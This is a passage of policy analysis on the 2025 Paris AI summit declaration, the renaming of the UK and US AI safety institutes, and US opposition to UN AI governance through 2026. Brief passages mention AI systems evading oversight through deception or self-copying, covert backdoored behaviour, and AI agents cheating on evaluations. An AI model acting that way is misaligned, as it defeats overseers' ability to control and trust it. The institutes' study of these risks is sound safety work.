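The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Like the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, it was not binding. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
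- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labor markets;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening cooperation on international governance.

The practical steps mostly concerned access, energy and work. A group of countries launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

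The declaration has one paragraph on safety, with three sentences and fewer than 70 words. In the first sentence, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In the third, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the declaration.

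| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of possible harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Severe risks, with examples | No description |
| Loss of control | Systems that depart from human intent | Evading oversight through deception or self-copying | Absent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Absent |
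| Next step on safety | Shared science, national policies based on risk, another summit | Proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit | More work on information integrity and transparency |

The clearest break is in the last row of the table. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have the proposals for thresholds ready by the Paris summit, but the declaration contains no thresholds and sets no new date for them. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

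These omissions predate Vance's speech on 11 February, so the speech cannot explain them. A draft from 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has exactly the same paragraph on safety as the final statement. The European Commission had received what it called the final version by 4 February, after discussing earlier drafts with member states on three dates in January.

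American pressure may still have played a part before then. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that Washington had demanded a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, France conceded at most one of the three, because the final text discusses energy use and the environment and repeatedly mentions UN initiatives. France's own loss of interest in severe risks, which Carnegie's analysts noticed in July 2024, is enough to explain why the text omits existential risk.

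### Who signed

News reports and CSIS put the number of signatories at 61 countries and blocs. The Canadian prime minister's website lists 60, including 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some of the confusion probably began with the French presidency's first release, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which listed Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and mixed governments with UN bodies, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face.

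China, which had not signed in Seoul, signed in Paris, as did India, Japan, Brazil and every member of the European Union. Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, four countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but the list alone does not show whether these four refused.

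The Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration but less safety content, which suggests that support for a summit text is a poor measure of cooperation on safety. China in particular gave up very little by signing. It endorsed wider access to AI, help for developing countries and a larger role for the UN, and accepted no restraint on its developers.

### Why the United States did not sign

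The American government gave no immediate reason for its refusal, according to Reuters. The best public evidence of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech on the summit's second day.

Vance began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He made four main points (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025). First, American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice for other countries. Second, excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Third, AI had to stay free of "ideological bias" and not be used for censorship. Fourth, the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

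Most of Vance's complaints were about European law. He said the European Union's Digital Services Act forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with legal costs. He warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that the United States would not accept it. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyze a promising technology and unfairly benefit the companies that already led the field.

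Vance said the United States wanted to work with other countries but needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quotes him as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The Spectator put a less conciliatory line at the top of its transcript, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

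The speech explains the administration's general attitude better than its objection to this text, which imposed no regulation. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison, who runs the British nonprofit Connected by Data, found the refusal unsurprising for the same reason. These explanations are plausible but secondhand. If they are right, a narrow statement about biological weapons and loss of control would have given the Americans less to object to than the one France wrote.

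The speech also suggests how the administration saw the AI race. Vance promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He warned other countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). This language of rivalry fits the structural reading. But Aschenbrenner had imagined leaders who raced despite fearing superintelligence, whereas Vance argued that the danger was overstated. He said he had never met a technology that called so clearly for the opposite of caution. A government with that view would have little reason to seek a limit on AI, even if China offered one and inspectors could verify it.

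### Why the United Kingdom did not sign

The Americans reportedly objected that the declaration was too multilateral, while British officials said it was too vague about how multilateral governance would work. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

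The text partly supports the British complaint. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, without explaining what either would do. They also did not mention AI's use in cyberattacks or weapons development. A footnote in the Élysée version restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", but the Bletchley text included biotechnology and cybersecurity under the same restriction.

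The government said much less about what it would have signed. On the day, the minister responsible for AI said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). A member of the House of Lords then asked in writing whether the government would propose amendments. The minister Lord Vallance replied that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and repeated the points about governance and security, but he proposed no changes (Vallance, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister answered a third peer with almost the same sentence that Vallance had used in February (Twycross, 2025).

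This vagueness encouraged suspicion that Britain was following Washington. Tennison wondered whether ministers objected to anything in the text or just wanted to stay "on the good side of Trump and US investors". Lawyers at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the government hoped to gain from a reset in American trade policy, and thought the refusal to sign might be more a signal to markets and trading partners than a major policy change. Starmer's spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US."

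Britain's other decisions at the summit count somewhat against the theory that it declined the declaration to please the Trump administration. Twycross wrote that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists the United Kingdom among ten governments supporting a coalition on AI's environmental effects, which the UN Environment Programme helped to lead. A government that only wanted to please the Trump administration would probably have avoided a UN-backed environmental project. Still, the declaration drew the most attention, and declining it was the easiest way to side publicly with Washington. The available evidence does not show how much this influenced Britain's decision.

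Britain was not rejecting safety work under either account of its motive. It kept its institute, which it renamed days later, and in her letter Twycross restated the government's ambition to pass AI legislation.

### Reactions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement that Anthropic published, he predicted that AI systems could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, together with outside evaluators. His first request, however, was that democracies keep their lead over authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips. The most prominent complaint from an AI company about the neglect of safety therefore included an argument for competing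 harder against China.

Other company leaders were more comfortable with the new emphasis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that AI carried risks but that the biggest was missing out. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) compared the event to a technology trade show and found that the American and British refusals had little effect on the mood. Labor leaders were among the more cautious speakers. Christy Hoffman, head of the UNI Global Union, warned that a transition to AI that included workers was "far from guaranteed".

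Many safety researchers were angry at the French. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it thought the text was vague and unambitious. The researcher Daniel Eth wrote that if the text did not address chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, "then the US should not sign it". After the US and UK refused to sign, he said he was proud of both governments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* collects these posts.

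British campaigners were more divided. The fact-checking charity Full Fact told Computer Weekly that refusing to sign could undercut Britain's credibility on trustworthy AI. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticized the declaration itself for failing to build on earlier safety commitments and offering no way to hold companies accountable. But she saw promise in the environmental coalition and a new foundation for public-interest AI.

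Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, defended the summit, arguing that critics cared too much about the declaration. He said he had seen many summits end in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that what mattered was whether they produced institutions and money. The new foundation, Current AI, had an initial $400 million. By that standard the summit achieved more than its critics acknowledged, though little of the money was for the risks discussed at Bletchley.

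MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, welcomed the summit's change of subject as a chance to permanently marginalize "so-called existential risks". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* also praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation. Safety researchers disagreed with MacCarthy about whether the risks were real, but agreed that the summit had turned away from them.

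### What the refusals are evidence of

The refusal of the United States and the United Kingdom to sign the Paris declaration is weak evidence that governments will reject safety commitments. Coordination skeptics can cite it because the United States has the most advanced AI companies and the United Kingdom started the summits. But nobody in Paris asked either country to accept a binding limit, a threshold or an inspection. Some of the people who most wanted such commitments urged governments not to sign, and the British government gave the text's weakness on security as one reason for refusing. A government could therefore have declined to sign because it cared too little about AI risk or because it cared a great deal.

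The weakness of the declaration's text supports the skeptics more than the missing signatures do. The governments that promised in Seoul to work on thresholds could have recorded their progress in Paris, or at least set another date. Doing so would have required no inspectors and given no advantage to a rival, but they let the work drop from the declaration. In models of the AI race, countries want to avoid a shared danger but struggle to trust one another. The Paris process failed before trust became an issue, because the hosts no longer considered severe risks important enough to include in a nonbinding text.

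The change extended beyond the Paris summit and its French hosts. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, as Lawfare noted, does not contain the word "safety". The leaders who agreed to it included those of France, which had signed the Paris declaration, and of Britain and the United States, which had refused.

A change of government explains the American part of this fairly well, but not the French part. Macron was president when France signed the Bletchley Declaration, when it joined the Seoul commitments and when it moved severe risks to the side rooms in Paris. By then, however, France was the host, with investors to attract and a national AI company, Mistral, to promote. That supports the structural reading's emphasis on commercial competition. Bouverot's "science fiction" remark fits the threat-driven reading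 just as well, since officials who doubt a danger will readily put investment ahead of guarding against it.

The two explanations differ on what would happen if the danger came to seem real. Soon after the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the next one back to Bletchley's goals. He wanted separate, narrower talks on security risks, which he thought Washington would find less threatening than broad regulation. He admitted that agreement looked nearly impossible, but said a major AI security incident might change that quickly. By November 2026, Macron, who had earlier told investors to rush, was sponsoring a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

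## The renaming of the British and American safety institutes, and their work since

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The US Department of Commerce renamed the American institute in June 2025. In December the international network they both belonged to dropped "safety" from its name as well. The institutes' funding, staff, tests and publications are better evidence of what the governments will do than the new names, which are easy to adopt.

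### Britain, February 2025

Kyle explained the change in a UK government press release on 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would keep studying how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

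The press release covered what criminals and hostile states might do with AI, but not the possibility of people losing control of it, which governments had raised at Bletchley. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be working on "AI running amok".

Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. In a written statement the same day (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". He had also told it to test models from any country, whether openly released or not.

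Kyle wrote in the statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always" had. That was only partly true, because according to Meyer, the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also asked the institute to study harms to society. The institute had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services. Kyle said other programs in his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias.

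### The United States, June 2025

In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the renaming announcement kept "safety" in the American institute's name and left its duties largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the pretext of national security and promised to free innovators from them.

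Despite this language, CAISI kept the institute's central job of testing commercial models through voluntary agreements with their developers. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This favors dangers that testers can already measure over those that might appear in later systems. He also told it to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI, even though a model that deceives its evaluators would be a problem whichever country built it.

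| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and free speech | Dropped; Kyle left bias to other programs | No work on bias; Lutnick criticized "censorship" |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Crime | Added, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Missing from the press release, included ten days later | Not mentioned |
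| Foreign AI systems | Tests of models from every country | Added: comparisons with adversaries' AI and searches for backdoors |
| Regulation abroad | Not mentioned | Added: guarding against "burdensome" foreign rules for American technology |

The last two rows show how the American center's purpose changed. Lutnick wanted it to measure the country's lead over its rivals, secure American "dominance" of international standards and argue against other governments' regulations. Britain had no comparable plans for its institute.

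The Trump administration changed the American institute's name again in autumn 2026, after it adopted "super intelligence" (SI) as its official term for AI in general. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its duties on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

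### Money and staff

The British institute grew after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Its parent department, DSIT, reported that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by the end of the 2025–26 financial year. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to a letter from House members (2026) asking for more. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on a website about grants, says this matched the two previous years. If so, the institute's funding did not change when the Trump administration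 renamed it.

By 2026 the administration wanted to spend more on CAISI. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The budget request for 2027 would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million, about a third of the British institute's budget, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

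The budget officials said the increase would pay for tests on cyber, chemical and biological threats, but would also speed up the adoption of American AI abroad and support American "dominance over foreign competitors". Competition with China may have protected CAISI's safety testing while the administration was cutting other scientific work.

CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns lost the job after four days. In a letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026). In November the head of NIST was still CAISI's acting director. Britain's institute also had an interim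 director in December 2025, but there is no sign of similar turmoil there.

### Testing models before release

Most developers had been slow to give British testers the early access that governments planned at Bletchley, but access improved after the renamings. DSIT says the AI Security Institute has agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

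Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. A finished model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a joint task force, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

These tests are the clearest case of governments keeping a Bletchley summit promise better after 2025 than before. They also fit Lutnick's mandate, because an administration that opposes regulation can still want to know what American models could do in an enemy's hands. But when NIST announced the agreements, it described them as a way to share information and encourage developers to improve their products, not as a power to block a release.

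### What the public can read

The British institute has continued to publish, releasing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In July 2026 it warned that tests that use too little computing power can underestimate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

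In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

The pause was not complete, as NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could be downloaded by anyone. CAISI found that it was probably the most capable model of this kind at its release, and that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It also seemed harder to manipulate than other open Chinese models, although NIST (2026) noted that anyone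 running such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

Ro Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, linked the halt to the lack of a permanent director. In late November, the GLM-5.2 report was still the newest model assessment on CAISI's web page.

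In late 2026, CAISI was still publishing guidance on testing models but rarely published the results of its own tests. NIST was inviting comments on CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift, the help a person gets from AI beyond what they already know. It had also published CAISI's advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research".

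One of its partners, the company Scale AI, did publish results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with the government, which chose chemistry as the subject, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about two-thirds right. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The partnership began in February 2025, when the American institute still had "safety" in its name, so this work on a severe risk continued through two changes of name.

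### Alignment and loss of control

The British institute still studies whether AI systems could escape human control. Its research areas include alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that do not). It also tests whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or do AI research on their own. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

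The institute has continued to work on these subjects, despite an early fear in Fortune that it would abandon them. Greenberg reported that the institute's December 2025 study found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments, and no spontaneous harmful behavior. In December 2026, the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

There is much less public evidence of such work at CAISI. The center has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and its advice on training incidents may also apply to systems that behave in unexpected ways. But neither version of its official duties mentions alignment or human control. This is the largest difference between the two institutes' work, and it was already visible in their 2025 announcements.

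### The international network

The network of institutes continued but changed its stated purpose. Members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute announced the change on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government published a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the next day.

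All ten founding members remained, including the United States, and Britain became the network's coordinator. China was still not a member. When the network began in 2024, its members hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to the mission statement from the Government of Canada. The 2025 press release uses "safety" only in the network's old name and never uses "risk". British officials wrote instead about measuring AI well enough for the public to trust and adopt it.

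The members' practical work was modest. They exchanged knowledge about evaluation and published a list of key practices and open questions. NIST also lists a joint exercise that the British and American institutes carried out in 2026. Such work can make one country's test results more useful to another, and any future agreement with inspections would need that. The Trump administration may have stayed in the network, while rejecting global governance of AI at the United Nations, because this work does not require governments to act on the results.

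### Narrowing or reframing

Critics saw the renamings as abandoning the public interest. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that Britain risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, feared instead that a shallow security check could give military AI systems official approval before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of their industry partners. Kyle had announced the British institute's new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's AI in public services. A different government unit negotiated that agreement, but the government was now testing the models of a company whose products it also hoped to use.

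Others thought the institutes had kept their main purpose under names that new governments found easier to defend. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the American change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

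In Britain, the evidence supports Hogarth on severe risks. The institute's staff and its access to models grew, and it continued its research on loss of control. Birtwistle was right about bias, which the government openly removed from the institute's work. But the institute still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient as AI spreads.

The American evidence is more mixed. CAISI's testing agreements, chemistry research and steady budget support Carson's view. Its pause in publication, the departure of two directors and its silence on loss of control support the critics, as does the Associated Press report that officials had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Some people worried that political appointees would soften its findings, while others hoped the connection would bring it more money and influence.

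The renaming probably did not cause CAISI's troubles, which began almost a year later, in spring 2026, around the time CAISI was signing its new testing agreements. A more direct cause was that CAISI was part of an administration that could dismiss its director and withhold its reports without consulting anyone abroad. This partly supports the political-cycle reading, although the same administration also tried to more than double CAISI's budget.

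The reframing did win the center support in both parties. The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senator Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, according to the letter text from his office, and Khanna wanted it to expose more Chinese propaganda. Such support may keep American testers employed, but it would make working with Chinese testers harder.

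## The American rejection of global governance at the United Nations

The American testing center stayed in its network of ten members, but American diplomats resisted a much larger project at the United Nations. In September 2024, while Joe Biden was still in office, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments. Diplomats spent another eight months negotiating the details and finished in August 2025. By then, the US government wanted the UN to have as small a role in AI as possible.

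### What the General Assembly created

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, approved the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution A/RES/79/325. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and do not represent governments, and no more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. Each year they review existing research in a report that must be "non-prescriptive", so they can describe dangers but cannot tell governments how to respond. Yoshua Bengio's earlier safety report had much the same restriction.

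The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and researchers exchange experience. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to development and to narrow digital divides between and within countries. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its seven listed subjects. The panel and the Dialogue have no authority to inspect developers or impose binding limits. Both are limited to non-military AI, a restriction that Russia's delegate stressed after the resolution was adopted.

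The Assembly did not give them much money either. It told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and asked donors to help. According to a transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), a UN official estimated that some of the new work would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026 but could not yet estimate the cost of the rest.

The most ambitious paragraph requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Their conclusions will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

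In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States did not block it, but dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, putting its disagreement with those passages on record. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text. The American delegate also rejected "undue influence" by global bodies over AI, described the panel as non-binding and said governments had no need to negotiate common understandings. The United States was thus willing to accept a panel of scientists and a yearly discussion, provided that the discussion did not become a negotiation.

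### Kratsios at the Security Council

The American position sounded much harder four weeks later, when the Security Council debated AI on 24 September. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, although the United States and the four other permanent members can veto them. Bengio told the meeting that some AI systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to make sure such systems would follow instructions. He also called for better ways to verify agreements, because countries that did not trust each other would need them.

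Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, thanked Bengio and then dismissed the concern. He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the "ideological fixations" that endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as saying that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

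No one at the meeting had the power to assert such control, and the previous month's resolution did not grant it. Kratsios objected to where such efforts might lead. He said that broad regulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilize relations between countries, and responded that American national-security systems would meet the standards of American law.

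Kratsios offered other governments technology through a new export program. It would sell them complete packages of American AI, which allies and trading partners could use to build "sovereign" systems of their own. He asked the other Council members to pursue similar "dealmaking and diplomacy". Kratsios (2026) repeated the offer in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, and contrasted it with "imposing global standards". Countries that accepted would get chips and models, but in his Security Council statement Kratsios did not promise them test results or any say over what American companies built.

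This was a sharp change from 2024. In March, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus. In December, Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI's opportunities and risks (Digital Watch, *9821st meeting*). The resolution was nonbinding, and the Biden administration did not offer to put American companies under UN authority. It led such discussions because they required little of the United States and let it shape the wording, an influence the Trump administration gave up.

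The Assembly met to launch the Global Dialogue the day after Kratsios spoke. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the American government stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS pointed out that the administration's AI Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In its view, Kratsios meant to do this by shrinking the role of those bodies, whereas an earlier government might have tried to lead them.

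By February 2026 the United States no longer accepted even the scientific panel. When the General Assembly met on 12 February to appoint the 40 experts recommended by Secretary-General António Guterres, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with a state-owned bank.

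The American delegate's statement was about the UN, apart from an objection to the panel "as currently constituted", which might suggest a complaint about its members. The delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organization to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The panel's mandate had not changed since August.

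### An objection to safety cooperation or to the UN?

If the Trump administration objected mainly to the UN, it might still agree to safety measures in another setting. Some of its own explanations suggest this. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington argued the UN was the wrong venue for managing AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that the State Department spoke in favor of "like-minded nations working together".

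The administration still supported some security projects at the UN. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios's statement, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. A month later, the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". The United States also joined a consensus in that committee on UN cybersecurity talks, though in its *Explanation of vote* it warned against "exorbitant" new costs.

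| Forum | Subject | American position |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, August 2025 | Creating the AI panel and Dialogue | Let the resolution pass, with reservations |
| General Assembly, September 2025 | Biological weapons | Proposed verification with AI |
| Security Council, September 2025 | AI and international security | Rejected global governance of AI |
| Disarmament committee, late 2025 | Cybersecurity | Joined consensus |
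| Network of testing institutes, December 2025 | Measuring advanced AI | Remained a member |
| General Assembly, February 2026 | Appointing the AI panel | Voted against |

Three of the American positions that favored cooperation were also taken at the UN or called for its help, so the venue does not explain this record very well. Each of the three dealt with a narrow subject, such as a banned weapon or attacks on computer networks. The network of institutes, whose members compare ways of testing models, also has a narrow subject.

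The biological weapons proposal is easy to overrate. It would have inspectors use AI to check whether countries were making weapons they had already banned, but the inspectors would not check what anyone was doing with AI. A government that wants better laboratory inspections can still refuse all inspections of data centers.

Several American objections would also apply in any other forum, including a smaller group of allies. Kratsios opposed broad regulation of AI by anyone, and he did not believe in the most extreme risk that an agreement would be meant to prevent. In February the American delegate warned the UN against stifling technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

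The administration most likely objected both to general rules for AI and to the UN itself. It was willing to cooperate on specific threats it took seriously, but in 2025 loss of control was not one of them. That fits the threat-driven reading, and so does the political contrast with 2024, since the two administrations disagreed about the danger as well as about the UN. The structural reading explains the vote against the panel less well. A country that fears its rivals will cheat has good reason to refuse a limit on its own companies, but a panel of 40 scientists summarizing published research would not have slowed any American company.

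A clearer test would be whether the same officials would discuss AI limits with one rival, away from the UN. By September 2026, Kratsios was talking publicly about dialogue with China.

### The panel's first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and finds that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. According to the United Nations (2026), the experts also said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

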